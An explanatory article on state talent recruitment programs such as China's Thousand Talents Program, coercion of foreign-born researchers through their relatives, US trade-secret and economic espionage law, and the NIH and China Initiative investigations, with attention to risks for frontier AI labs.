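# State talent recruitment programs and family-based leverage over foreign-born AI researchers

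## What are talent recruitment programs and pressure through relatives?

In a talent recruitment program, a state offers researchers abroad pay, posts or grants to work for it, either full-time or alongside their existing jobs. Many countries run these programs, but China's have drawn the most scrutiny, especially the Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008. Pressure through relatives is a different practice, in which a government threatens, punishes or rewards family members at home to get someone abroad to do something, keep quiet or come back. Its best-known targets are dissidents and journalists. People discuss the two together in the context of artificial intelligence because a few companies, most of them American, know how to build the most capable systems, and many leading AI researchers were educated in China.

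### Inducement and coercion

Inducement means offering a researcher something she wants, such as a salary, a professorship or a laboratory with its own budget. Coercion means threatening a penalty if she refuses, and when she lives out of the state's reach, the penalty can fall on her family. A fair test is whether refusing would leave her or her family worse off than before, for example because her brother would lose his job.

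Favours to relatives can be part of a recruitment offer or a means of pressure. Schooling for the researcher's own children is an ordinary part of a job package. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes one Chinese offer that included free education for the family, subsidised housing and $550,000 a year for research. A hospital bed for a researcher's father is closer to a threat, because an official can take it away again. US officials who decide on security clearances consider both inducements and threats. Under their current directive, quoted in *Understanding Guideline B* on the jobs site ClearedJobs.Net, they consider whether foreign ties could make someone vulnerable to being "manipulated or induced" to help a foreign interest, or to "pressure or coercion".

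American officials define talent programs differently. NCSC means an effort that a foreign government or institution organises, manages or funds to recruit scientists, engineers or students, whatever their citizenship. The White House science office uses a much broader definition in *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (Prabhakar, 2024), which counts any position or activity that brings compensation, including honorific titles and free travel, from a foreign country or an entity based in one. Read literally, that includes a salaried job at a software firm in Toronto, so the guidelines list exceptions, including conference talks, the Nobel Prize and sabbaticals at places like Oxford. They also name foreign programs that do not conflict with American interests, among them the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and Japan's fellowships for young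 scientists.

Congress has defined a narrower category, the "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a program must meet two conditions to fit the definition. First, its terms must include at least one of nine features, such as the unauthorised transfer of intellectual property, a duty to recruit others, a duty to hide the arrangement from the employer or funder, or a contract that the researcher cannot leave except in extraordinary circumstances. Second, the sponsor must be a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, plus any that the Secretary of State adds), an entity based in one, or an institution or program on a US government list. The same contract from a Swiss university that is not on such a list would not meet the definition. A program can meet it without anyone stealing anything, because a clause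 against quitting satisfies the first condition.

Scholars usually call pressure through relatives coercion-by-proxy. Adamson and Tsourapas (2020), in *At Home and Abroad*, define it as actual or threatened sanctions against a person inside a state's territory to repress someone outside it. They treat it as one form of transnational repression, a government's use of threats or force to control people beyond its borders. They point out that it is easy for states to use because the police act at home, violate no other country's sovereignty and attract little press. Outsiders find it hard to count cases for the same reasons.

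Adamson and Tsourapas also distinguish three purposes a government may have: to punish someone for what she has done, to deter her from doing something, or to compel her to act. Compulsion is the main worry for an AI laboratory, but much of the research on relatives concerns punishment and deterrence. *Going after the family*, for example, describes regimes that repress the non-activist relatives of critics abroad to silence, undermine and punish those critics. Silencing a dissident gives the government what it wanted, but to get a secret out of an engineer, officials must stay in contact, tell her what to fetch and have some way of checking what she sends. Proof that a state threatens its critics' families therefore shows that it has the means and the willingness to pressure relatives, but not that this method works for acquiring technology.

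### What a frontier lab holds

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Several of its assets would interest a rival state, and the ways they could leave the company differ considerably.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Nobody can memorise them. A model with a trillion weights, for example, fills two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and reciting one weight per second would take about 32,000 years. A thief has to move large files instead, which gives a security team a chance to detect the theft.

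Algorithmic secrets are unpublished details about how to train a model, such as which mixture of data worked, what order to train in, and which promising idea failed after three months of expensive computing. Many of these take only minutes to explain. An engineer who has worked on them for two years remembers them whether she wants to or not, and could pass them on in a casual conversation.

An engineer can remember only part of a chip or data-centre design. The full layout of a processor, or the software that spreads a job over thousands of them, is far too detailed to memorise. But an experienced engineer could remember the main design choices and describe how the chips connect and where the bottleneck was. Knowing this might save a competent team elsewhere months.

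Controls on copying can therefore protect weights quite well in principle, but they hardly protect algorithmic secrets. The law has a similar gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), the Justice Department argues that an employee can steal a trade secret by memorizing it. But the department also accepts that people may profit from knowledge and skill they developed lawfully, and it warns prosecutors that without copied files, defendants may argue that "great minds think alike". The line between a secret and a skill is especially hard to draw in AI research, where someone who works out why a training run kept failing both learns a secret and gets better at her job.

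### Five acts that people often confuse

Mei Zhao, a hypothetical researcher, earned her first degree in Hangzhou and her doctorate in Illinois. She trains language models at a frontier lab in San Francisco, and her parents still live in Hangzhou.

Suppose first that Zhao resigns and takes a professorship in her home city, funded by a talent grant. This is lawful as long as she takes no trade secrets or export-controlled technology with her. NCSC discusses such departures under the heading "talent poaching" and argues that gaining an expert can be more valuable than gaining the technology itself. That may well be true, but it is an argument about competition and gives no grounds to accuse Zhao of wrongdoing.

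Or she stays in San Francisco and spends her summers running a small group at the Hangzhou university, with her employer's written consent. A frontier lab would probably refuse, but if it agrees, the second post is legal. NCSC writes that association with talent plans "by itself is not illegal". The rules are stricter where federal research money is involved. Under the guidelines Prabhakar issued, staff of federal research agencies may not join any foreign talent program, and scientists with a substantive role in a federally funded project must disclose any contracts with such programs and certify that none is malign. These duties do not apply to a company engineer who works on no such project. Her limits come mainly from her employment contract.

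In another version, Zhao takes the summer post and tells nobody, which makes it an undisclosed affiliation. At a private company, this is most likely a breach of contract, and she can lose her job. If she leaves the post off a federal grant application, she can be prosecuted, because the government relied on what she declared. In both cases the wrong is the concealment. She may have hidden the post because she was passing on secrets or because she expected her employer to say no, and the concealment alone doesn't show which.

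A researcher who copies design files to a private account before leaving her job, intending to use them in a start-up she plans to found in Shanghai, commits theft of trade secrets. The crime does not require a talent program, and it would be the same if the start-up were in Palo Alto.

Finally, an official visits Zhao's parents, asks about her work and mentions her father's pension. A week later she receives a message asking for her lab's training method. NCSC warns that foreign adversaries can coerce trusted insiders in universities, and this is roughly how such coercion would look at a company. If she sends the method, she has spied under pressure. The threat may count in her favour with a prosecutor or a court, but it does not by itself make the transfer lawful. If she refuses or reports the message, she has broken no law and is the victim of a threat.

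Each of these acts needs its own evidence, but people tend to conflate them in public debate. For example, they count scientists with undisclosed positions as thieves, or treat people who returned to their home countries as suspects.

### Two American offences

US law has two crimes for stolen business secrets, both from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Each starts from a trade secret, which is information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that has economic value because others do not know it. The text in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2011) includes methods and computer code, "whether tangible or intangible", so model weights and an unpublished training recipe can both qualify. The differences, as the Congressional Research Service lays them out, are these:

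| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will follow | Not required |
| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
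| Largest standard fine for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |

In plain words, the first crime is stealing from a company, and the second, economic espionage, is doing so for a foreign state. A foreign buyer alone does not make a theft economic espionage. Zhao's start-up in Shanghai would count as a "foreign instrumentality" only if the Chinese government substantially owned, controlled, sponsored or dominated it. She could also commit economic espionage without wanting to help Beijing, if she knew her theft would help it.

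Security analysts often see less distance between a Chinese company and the Chinese state. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, from a technology think tank in Washington, cites a 2017 law that obliges all Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work. That law gives labs good reason to worry about where their secrets end up, but an economic espionage conviction requires more specific evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, the model instruction for federal trials in California and neighbouring states, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the particular defendant intended or knew that a foreign government or its agent would benefit. A theft conviction can stand even when an espionage conviction does not. In August 2026, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, a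 judge acquitted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of espionage and upheld his conviction for theft.

### Why the evidence is mostly about China

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, is the most relevant agency here. According to ITIF, the government formed it in 1983 by merging several existing bodies, including parts of the police ministry. It has a central office, provincial departments and city bureaus, and ITIF reports that its Jiangsu provincial department has been involved in targeting American aerospace technology. The police ministry still exists, and the army has its own intelligence arms, so a family visited by the authorities may never learn which office sent the visitor.

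NCSC says no nation has targeted Western research as aggressively as China. Finding such threats is the agency's job, but China also ranks first for transnational repression in figures from outside government. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) counts 1,375 physical incidents worldwide between 2014 and 2025. China accounts for 319 of them, a little under a quarter, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression*. Freedom House, the democracy-monitoring group that keeps the database of these incidents, says at least 54 governments have tried to silence dissidents abroad, with China, Turkey and Russia the most prolific. The database records direct attacks on people abroad, so it is at best an indirect guide to threats against their families at home.

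A second reason for China's prominence is that much of the documentation on scientists comes from American prosecutors, funding agencies and congressional staff, who have searched far harder for Chinese ties than for Iranian or Turkish ones. China also combines well-funded recruitment, a large security apparatus and a great many emigrant scientists, and few other states have all three. Adamson and Tsourapas give examples of other states putting pressure on relatives, including Egypt, Iran, North Korea, Turkey and Tajikistan.

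A Chinese background is not a measure of risk, because where a person comes from, which passport she holds and where her relatives live are separate facts. Zhao may be an American citizen whose parents never left Hangzhou. A colleague from the same university may have a Chinese passport and a whole family in Vancouver. A third researcher, born in Ohio, may have a mother-in-law in Shenyang. Talent studies generally record only where a person comes from, and imperfectly, because they count anyone whose first degree is from a university in China as a Chinese-origin researcher. Pressure through relatives depends mostly on where the relatives live. Accordingly, a federal clearance guideline reprinted by FindLaw (2025) treats it as a concern if close relatives are not US citizens or "may be subject to duress".

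NCSC says its concern is China's government and intelligence services, not Chinese people or Chinese Americans, whom it describes as frequent victims of that government. The research-security law likewise requires federal research agencies to carry out its rules on talent programs without targeting or stigmatising anyone for race, ethnicity or national origin.

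## How do the Thousand Talents Program and its successors work, and whom do they attract?

For decades, most Chinese scientists who earned doctorates in the United States stayed there. Ninety percent of the Chinese citizens who received American doctorates in science or engineering in 2005 were still in the country ten years later, according to survey figures cited in *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas et al., 2019). The Chinese Communist Party created the Thousand Talents Program in 2008 to bring more of these scientists back.

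Before the Thousand Talents Program, the Chinese Academy of Sciences started its Hundred Talents Program in 1994 and at first let participants keep their jobs abroad. Too many took the award and then rarely turned up, according to *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Around 2004 the academy changed its policy on part-time places. China's education ministry, however, offered more part-time Changjiang Scholar professorships because few people abroad would commit to full-time ones.

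Li Yuanchao, who then ran the party's Organisation Department, thought he could improve on earlier recruitment efforts. The political scientist David Zweig told Peaple in *An Interview with David Zweig* (2024) that Li was a relatively liberal official who wanted to make Chinese science more innovative and cared less about acquiring foreign technology than Xi Jinping later did. Li's program at first offered only full-time posts because officials trusted the party's ability to mobilise people, but they lost that confidence after about two years.

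### How a researcher got an award

A party body called the Central Leading Group for Coordinating Talent Work ran the program from inside the Organisation Department, which also controls appointments to senior posts across the country. State agencies helped find candidates. The education ministry, for example, expected education officers at Chinese embassies to list Chinese-born researchers in their area, find out who was "inclined to return" and make plans to bring them home, according to the National Academies.

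Candidates needed a doctorate, experience at a well-known foreign university or research institute, and a strong publication record. The main program was for academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55. In 2011 the organisers opened it to foreigners, with a higher age limit. A youth branch, the Young Thousand Talents Program, began in 2010 and took scientists under 40.

A Chinese university or institute usually began the process by choosing a researcher, sometimes with help from recruiters abroad, and applying to the government on her behalf. Officials then arranged an interview and judged whether her work fitted the national five-year plans. If they approved, the university received money on top of its normal hiring budget and negotiated a contract with her. Because each university set its own terms, two people in the same program could have signed very different contracts.

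In *Tim Khang Testimony*, a statement to a congressional commission on China, Khang (2025) cites official Chinese figures showing that the Thousand Talents Program had recruited 5,208 people by 2015. Zweig and Kang, in *America Challenges China's National Talent Programs*, estimate about 7,000 over the program's life. Both numbers are small compared with the total for all national and local talent programs, which Khang says recruited at least 60,000 people from overseas between 2008 and 2016. Khang works for Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence on this kind of risk, but the underlying counts come from the Chinese government, which had its own reasons to report success.

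### What an offer was worth

The National Academies list the usual terms of a Thousand Talents award up to 2014:

| | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Money for research | 3.5 million yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| Settlement allowance | 1 to 1.5 million yuan | None |
| Extra salary | 400,000 yuan a year | 30,000 yuan for each month in China |
| Housing | None | Use of an apartment |

If the university in Hangzhou had offered a full-time award to Mei Zhao's old doctoral supervisor, a professor in Illinois who earned $150,000 a year, she would have received a settlement allowance and extra salary worth 2.2 to 2.7 million yuan over three years (about $307,000 to $377,000 at the exchange rate the National Academies use). She would also have had $489,000 to spend on a laboratory. But she would have had to move her family and give up $450,000 in American salary. The award alone would not have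 replaced that salary, so the university's ordinary pay would have had to make up the difference.

The part-time version paid far less in total. She would have earned 180,000 yuan (about $25,000) over three years for spending two months in Hangzhou each summer, with another $70,000 for research. Her monthly rate in China would have been almost the same as the full-time supplement of about 33,000 yuan. American professors often have their summers free, so she would have lost nothing by going, and the part-time award was plainly the better deal for someone with a good job in America.

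Packages varied a lot. Universities could also find a job for a spouse and a school for the children, or subsidise the purchase of a home. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who was later prosecuted, had a contract for up to $50,000 a month, roughly twelve times the standard part-time rate. Young scientists got less money for themselves but enough to start a research group. Inside Higher Ed puts the youth award at a 500,000-yuan subsidy plus a start-up grant of 1 to 3 million yuan.

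### What the contracts required

The best-known account of the contracts is *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, a 2019 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It described contracts that gave the Chinese institution rights to intellectual property the scientist produced, required her to keep the arrangement confidential, or required her to recruit other researchers. The subcommittee warned that such terms gave scientists a reason to lie on American grant applications and to run "shadow labs" in China that repeated their American work. Several of these terms later became part of the legal definition of a malign program.

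Nobody knows how typical these contracts were. The subcommittee relied heavily on contracts and case histories from federal agencies, which had mostly looked at people they already suspected, and it did not calculate what share of all contracts contained each clause. Since each university negotiated its own contracts, a few bad ones are weak evidence about several thousand others. The practice may have continued. DTEX's *The Persistence of China’s Talent System* reports that some application forms ask for intellectual property, but DTEX sells software against insider threats, and "some" could mean very few.

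Some of these clauses would look ordinary in another setting. Employers around the world claim their staff's inventions, and universities expect a new professor to bring students and postdocs with her. If Zhao's supervisor had moved to Hangzhou for good, a clause giving the university her future patents would have harmed nobody in Illinois, but if she had kept both jobs, two universities could have claimed the same invention. A clause that forbids a scientist to tell her main employer about a second job is different, because it prevents that employer from spotting the conflict.

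### Why part-time posts caused the trouble

In 2010 the organisers gave in and offered part-time places, and most of the people they wanted took that option. Zweig and a colleague examined 501 of the first 1,500 participants and found that 73.5% took part only part-time. Zweig and Kang (2020) likewise write that 75% of participants remained abroad. Both figures draw on Zweig's research, so they are not independent. The National Academies also rely on his research for much of what they write about China.

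The part-time share was probably lower for the program as a whole than in its early years. The youth branch required people to work full-time in China, and according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), it made offers to more than 3,500 researchers between 2011 and 2017. If the usual total of 7,000 to 8,000 recruits includes most of these, the part-time share must have been well below three-quarters by the end. Part-time appointments were typical of the senior scientists, who also had large American laboratories and federal grants.

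The National Academies explain the American objection as a concern about repeated transfers of knowledge. A scientist who travels back and forth can carry over new results every year and may build a laboratory in China that mirrors her American one, while a scientist who studies in the United States and then goes home takes what she knows only once. In his interview with Peaple, Zweig called the part-timers "the crux of America's problem" because they run research laboratories in the United States and seem generally willing to share what they know.

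Zweig and Kang think the US government overstated the danger. The main abuse they describe is "double dipping", in which a researcher secretly draws two full-time salaries or holds American and Chinese grants at the same time. They found little theft of technology in such cases. They were more troubled by a branch of the program that hired senior American scientists, sometimes in secret. These scientists then took the results of research funded by American taxpayers to China, which was not necessarily illegal either.

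A short visit may also transfer less than either government assumed. Scientists learn many skills only by working next to someone who has them. During the Cold War, British physicists matched Soviet measurements on sapphire crystals only after a Russian visitor showed them that he used oil from his own skin to grease the thread holding the crystal. Even then, it took them about a year to get it right. Thousand Talents visitors often had little time for such teaching. Some promised long stays to win the award and then came for less, and administrators with quotas to fill ignored this. Local scientists resented the newcomers' pay, which probably also made skills harder to pass on.

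But in the sapphire story, one visit did reveal the trick. Many algorithmic secrets are just as quick to pass on, and a team that already trains large models could use them immediately. Part-time work is therefore probably a bigger risk for a frontier lab than for a biology department, although few frontier labs would allow it.

### What replaced the program

Chinese officials stopped being open about the program between 2017 and 2019. According to Khang, the labour ministry stopped publishing totals around 2017. The Senate subcommittee described how Chinese authorities began deleting online references to the program in 2018, as American investigators took an interest. Scientists' names disappeared from institutional websites.

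The following year the government merged five parts of the Thousand Talents Program, including the part-time and youth branches, into a new High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Program. The *Chinese Talent Program Tracker* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers 43 national programs and notes more than 200 at lower levels of government. It marks the old Thousand Talents branches as "absorbed" and the new program as "active". The merger makes it hard to say whether the Thousand Talents Program still exists, because the name has disappeared from public view but the offices that ran it and many of the offers they made seem to have continued.

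Reuters reported in 2023 that the main successor was Qiming, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees. It offered help with buying a home and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). The bonuses were at least twice the old settlement allowance. Semiconductors were among its priorities, while the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Qiming did not publish the names of its recruits, so outsiders cannot count them or tell how many work on AI. It is also missing from CSET's list, whose newest entry dates from 2019.

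Provinces, cities and urban districts also run their own schemes. Zweig counted at least 183 local programs on an official website in October 2019, though that page has since gone offline. According to the National Academies, the US Defense Department stopped updating its list of Chinese talent programs because the names changed so often. DTEX argues that many city and district plans recruit under names that have never appeared on a Western screening list. If that is right, a lab that checks job applicants against a list of banned programs will miss many of the recruits it is trying to identify.

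Since 2024 China has also tried more open methods, including a visa for scientists and large research grants for foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The K visa took effect on 1 October 2025 and lets young science and technology graduates apply without an employer's invitation. Such a visa imposes no duties on its holder and pays her nothing, so it raises none of the worries about secret contracts, but it fits the same policy. The party's 2022 congress called talent "basic and strategic support" for national development in a report quoted by the Jamestown Foundation's *Talent Policies Drive Tech Race While Party Courts Sinologists*.

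The public evidence for 2025 and 2026 covers the visas and grants fairly well but includes hardly anything about Qiming. This could mean that Qiming is large and well hidden, or that it never grew much beyond the chip industry.

### Did the awards attract the best scientists?

The most careful study of whether these awards work is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, *Science*, 2023), which covers the youth branch. Among scientists who received offers in the program's first four rounds, between 2011 and 2013, it compares 339 who accepted and went to China to 73 who refused. This is a better comparison than one between returnees and all Chinese scientists abroad, because the selectors had judged everyone in both groups good enough for an award.

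Those who refused had stronger careers. In the summary by Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy, SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, the differences before the move were these:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Share with a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |

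The scientists who accepted were still good. More than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 science and engineering programs, and they outpublished about 85% of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. But they were much less likely to hold faculty posts than those who declined, which probably explains much of the choice. Unlike an assistant professor, who already had a research group, a postdoc working in someone else's laboratory could gain one within months by moving to China.

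To study the returnees' later output, Shi and colleagues used a different comparison group, matching each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early performance who had stayed in academia abroad. Over the next seven years, the returnees published 27% more papers than their matches, and the gain held in high-impact journals. They also published 2.4 times as many papers as last author, usually the head of the laboratory. When the researchers accounted for funding and team size, that figure fell to 1.4 times. This suggests that the money and staff the program provides explain a large part of the gain.

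Axios reports that the benefit of returning was largest in fields such as chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, which need expensive equipment and large teams. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists saw no comparable benefit. Yanbo Wang, one of the three researchers, said that the returnees had lacked the chance to lead their own groups in America and Europe, and that academic freedom still made the United States and Canada attractive in the less costly fields.

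Scientists who want to go home may differ from those who don't in ways that the study's matching on degrees and papers cannot capture. More importantly, everyone in the first comparison had an offer, so it cannot show how many of the 339 would have returned without one. Publications are also a poor measure of AI progress at companies, which often don't publish their best results. Modern AI is closer to chemistry than to pure mathematics in how much equipment it needs, and a Chinese employer with enough chips might offer a junior researcher the same kind of leap, but this is a guess from other fields that the study did not test.

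### Whom China attracts in AI

The best evidence on AI comes from researchers' career histories, which suggest that talent programs play a fairly small part. In spring 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced the careers of the people who wrote the technical papers of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable models had drawn worldwide attention earlier that year. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

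A newer study by Hoover and Stanford, described by Hsiao (2026) in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that China now produces researchers for the most advanced models who never trained, worked or published abroad, and that it is also winning back people who spent years at American institutions. On this view, visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap. A program that recruits people abroad cannot explain the researchers who were trained in China and stayed there. It might explain some of those who returned, but an American university on a CV does not show who, if anyone, paid for the researcher's return.

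China has had much less success recruiting people with no roots there. Non-Chinese researchers were eligible for the youth awards, but very few took them up, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved in the opposite direction, The Straits Times reports.

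That ratio comes from a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which recorded where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had studied and where they worked. It probably compares the number of researchers from China working in America with the number from America working in China at one moment. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the one in thirty as a researcher who moved from the United States to China, which could be misread as a count of people who left in a given year. If the ratio does compare those two groups, it leaves out Chinese researchers who went home after an American doctorate, the group the talent programs mostly attract. The ratio depends both on how many researchers each country produces and on where they would like to live.

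Read that way, the figure is good evidence that visas and grants have not yet made China a destination for foreign AI researchers, but it provides very little information about returnees. *Where China stands in the global race for talent* (2024), from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, had already argued that the country was far from competing with other centres for foreign talent, although it was improving.

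### Why people go back

Talent programs account for only a small share of all returns. Education ministry figures in Cao and colleagues show that the number of students who had ever returned from abroad rose from about 630,000 in 2010 to 3.1 million in 2017, an increase of about 2.5 million. All the talent programs together recruited 60,000 people, or about one for every forty of those returns, though the two periods do not match exactly.

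But most of those returnees had bachelor's or master's degrees, and the programs wanted people with doctorates and research careers. That group has moved much less. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the share was about 83% as of 2023, according to SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. By then the programs had been making generous offers for fifteen years, but they explain only part of the decline. Over the same years China also spent heavily on its universities, and its technology companies grew large enough to compete for staff.

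Jobs probably matter most in AI. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie study, described both a push and a pull in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). He pointed to a "formidable" Chinese industry, with firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose work and pay give researchers a reason to stay in China. The largest Qiming bonus in the range Reuters reported, a one-time payment of about $700,000, is probably less than many experienced researchers at American frontier labs earn in a year. A bonus could persuade someone who already wants to leave, or a young chip engineer, but it seems very unlikely to move a senior researcher by itself.

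American policy pushes in the same direction, though nobody has measured how strongly. MERICS warned in 2024 that leading researchers of Chinese descent might move to China if they felt targeted by Western policies. Chen's *Reverse Brain Drain* cites funding cuts and visa rules, along with Chinese recruitment packages, as reasons scientists leave. In October 2026, The Straits Times noted that the Trump administration had made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. Yet Ma also found, according to IANS, that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen over the previous three years, which he had not expected given the political tension. That share should have fallen if American policy were having a very strong effect.

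Family is the hardest reason to measure. The ministry's figures give the number of people but not their motives, and Shi and colleagues collected data on publications, careers, teams and grants. Career records don't show whether a researcher returned for her mother's sake or for the grant. Many people go home because a parent is ill, or because they want their children to grow up near their grandparents. An official who helps with a school place makes that decision easier, and a recruiter may well mention ageing parents in a first email.

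## How many US scientists hid foreign affiliations, and what happened to them?

Some scientists in the United States did not tell their universities or funders about their posts and grants in China. The most detailed figures come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which in 2018 began asking universities about their scientists' unreported foreign ties. Few of these scientists work on AI, so the figures mainly show how often researchers hid a foreign post, and why.

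### The NIH inquiries

*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and had contacted the institutions of 273 of them. It does not explain why NIH didn't contact the institutions of the others.

About half of the 273 cases began when NIH staff noticed that a scientist's grant documents did not match her publications. If Mei Zhao's old supervisor in Illinois had listed her Hangzhou laboratory as an affiliation in a journal article but left it off her grant application, for example, anyone who read both could have seen the discrepancy. Checking publications probably misses scientists who tried hard to hide a foreign post. Another 31% of cases came from self-disclosure, which seems to include institutions reporting their own staff, and the remaining 19% came from the FBI.

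The reviews had these results:

| Finding or outcome | Scientists | Share of the 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed foreign affiliation | 238 | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 197 | 72% |
| Undisclosed talent award | 140 | 51% |
| Undisclosed shares, patent or other financial interest | 54 | 20% |
| No violation | 10 | 4% |
| Fired or resigned | 122 | 45% |
| Excluded from NIH grants by the institution | 57 | 21% |
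| Removed from reviewing other people's grant applications | 214 | 78% |
| Review still open | 26 | 10% |

Almost half of the scientists had no undisclosed talent award, so hidden affiliations include much more than talent program membership. Of the 53 scientists the FBI referred, 49 (92%) had an undisclosed award, compared with 37% of those NIH staff found themselves. FBI agents may have worked from lists of talent program members, while NIH staff worked from publications.

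New cases peaked in 2019, but scientists kept losing their jobs after that. In June 2020, *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* (Mervis, 2020) reported 54 firings and resignations among 189 scientists under investigation. The total has since more than doubled, to 122. NIH could not fire anyone itself because it does not employ the scientists it funds, but universities that depend on its grants had a strong reason to act when NIH wrote to them. Valdez and colleagues do not separate dismissals from resignations, so the 122 may include some people who left for a better offer.

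Only three of these cases ended in a criminal conviction, about one for every forty jobs lost. Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return. Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University, who had lied to obtain NIH grants while building up rheumatology research in China, received 37 months in prison. The third person convicted was the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. The government recovered or secured about $39.6 million in repayments across 55 cases, 49 of which NIH and the institutions settled without the Justice Department.

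### Why the count is uncertain

The figure of 238 includes both honorary titles and second full-time jobs. The 197 scientists with undisclosed grants are better evidence of a problem that mattered to NIH, because the agency looks at a researcher's other grants to judge whether she has time for the work and whether somebody else is already paying for it. Lauer, who ran the NIH office that handled the inquiries, writes in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (2021) that hidden support led NIH to make ill-informed funding decisions, sometimes for duplicate projects.

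Scientists did not always know what they had to report. In July 2019, when many of the inquiries were already under way, NIH published a reminder of what counted as outside support. NIH said the duty to report it was not new, but many researchers had not read the rules that way. Other agencies required less disclosure. In *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, a federal appeals court found no evidence that the Energy Department had a conflict-of-interest policy for its grants. The policy at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, covered only financial interests above $10,000 connected to the funded research. Agencies have since tightened their rules, but a researcher who left a summer professorship off a form in 2016 may have broken NIH's rules without breaking any other agency's.

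Many universities had encouraged partnerships in China for years, and some knew about their professors' posts there. According to ProPublica, critics complained that the inquiries caught researchers who had followed accepted practice and whose universities knew, or should have known, about their work abroad. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien, who worked at a public medical college in Georgia, denied misleading anyone and said the college had singled him out because he was Chinese. Georgia's university system said it had legitimate and nondiscriminatory reasons for disciplining him. Other universities did not know about their professors' foreign ties, and Lauer told an interviewer that some university officials were shocked by what they learned about their own staff, Inside Higher Ed reports.

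Universities have sometimes had to pay settlements too. In September 2026, Ohio State agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose researchers' Chinese affiliations, including C.K. Shum's ties to the Thousand Talents Program, in applications to NASA and NSF (del Guidice, 2026, *Ohio State pays $2.1M settlement*). The university acknowledged "inappropriate foreign affiliations".

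The count also depends on whom investigators chose to examine. China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 NIH cases, and 202 of the scientists described themselves as Asian. Valdez and colleagues attribute this to China's recruiting efforts. Katz (2021), a former head of research at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Chinese-American colleagues there what they had experienced and heard of suspended funding and closer checks on the grants of people with Chinese collaborators. Recruiting and closer scrutiny could both explain the pattern. Reviewers who read some people's papers more carefully will find more omissions among them, and those omissions will still be real. Nobody has checked a random sample of grant holders. The 87% is a rate among people NIH already suspected, so it can't be used to estimate how many scientists in general hid a foreign post.

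### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight hacking, trade-secret theft and economic espionage. By 2020, FBI director Christopher Wray was saying that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. Prosecutors also charged professors, usually with making false statements or with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to get money by deceit. They argued that a scientist who hid a Chinese post had tricked an agency into paying for her research.

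The Justice Department never defined what made something a China Initiative case, so journalists at MIT Technology Review built their own database from court records and published the totals in December 2021. They found 77 cases. Nineteen included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, eight for economic espionage and eleven only for theft of trade secrets. Another 23 cases concerned "research integrity", mostly involving academics who had not disclosed Chinese posts or funding. Nearly 90% of all defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted by then, though many others were abroad or still awaiting trial.

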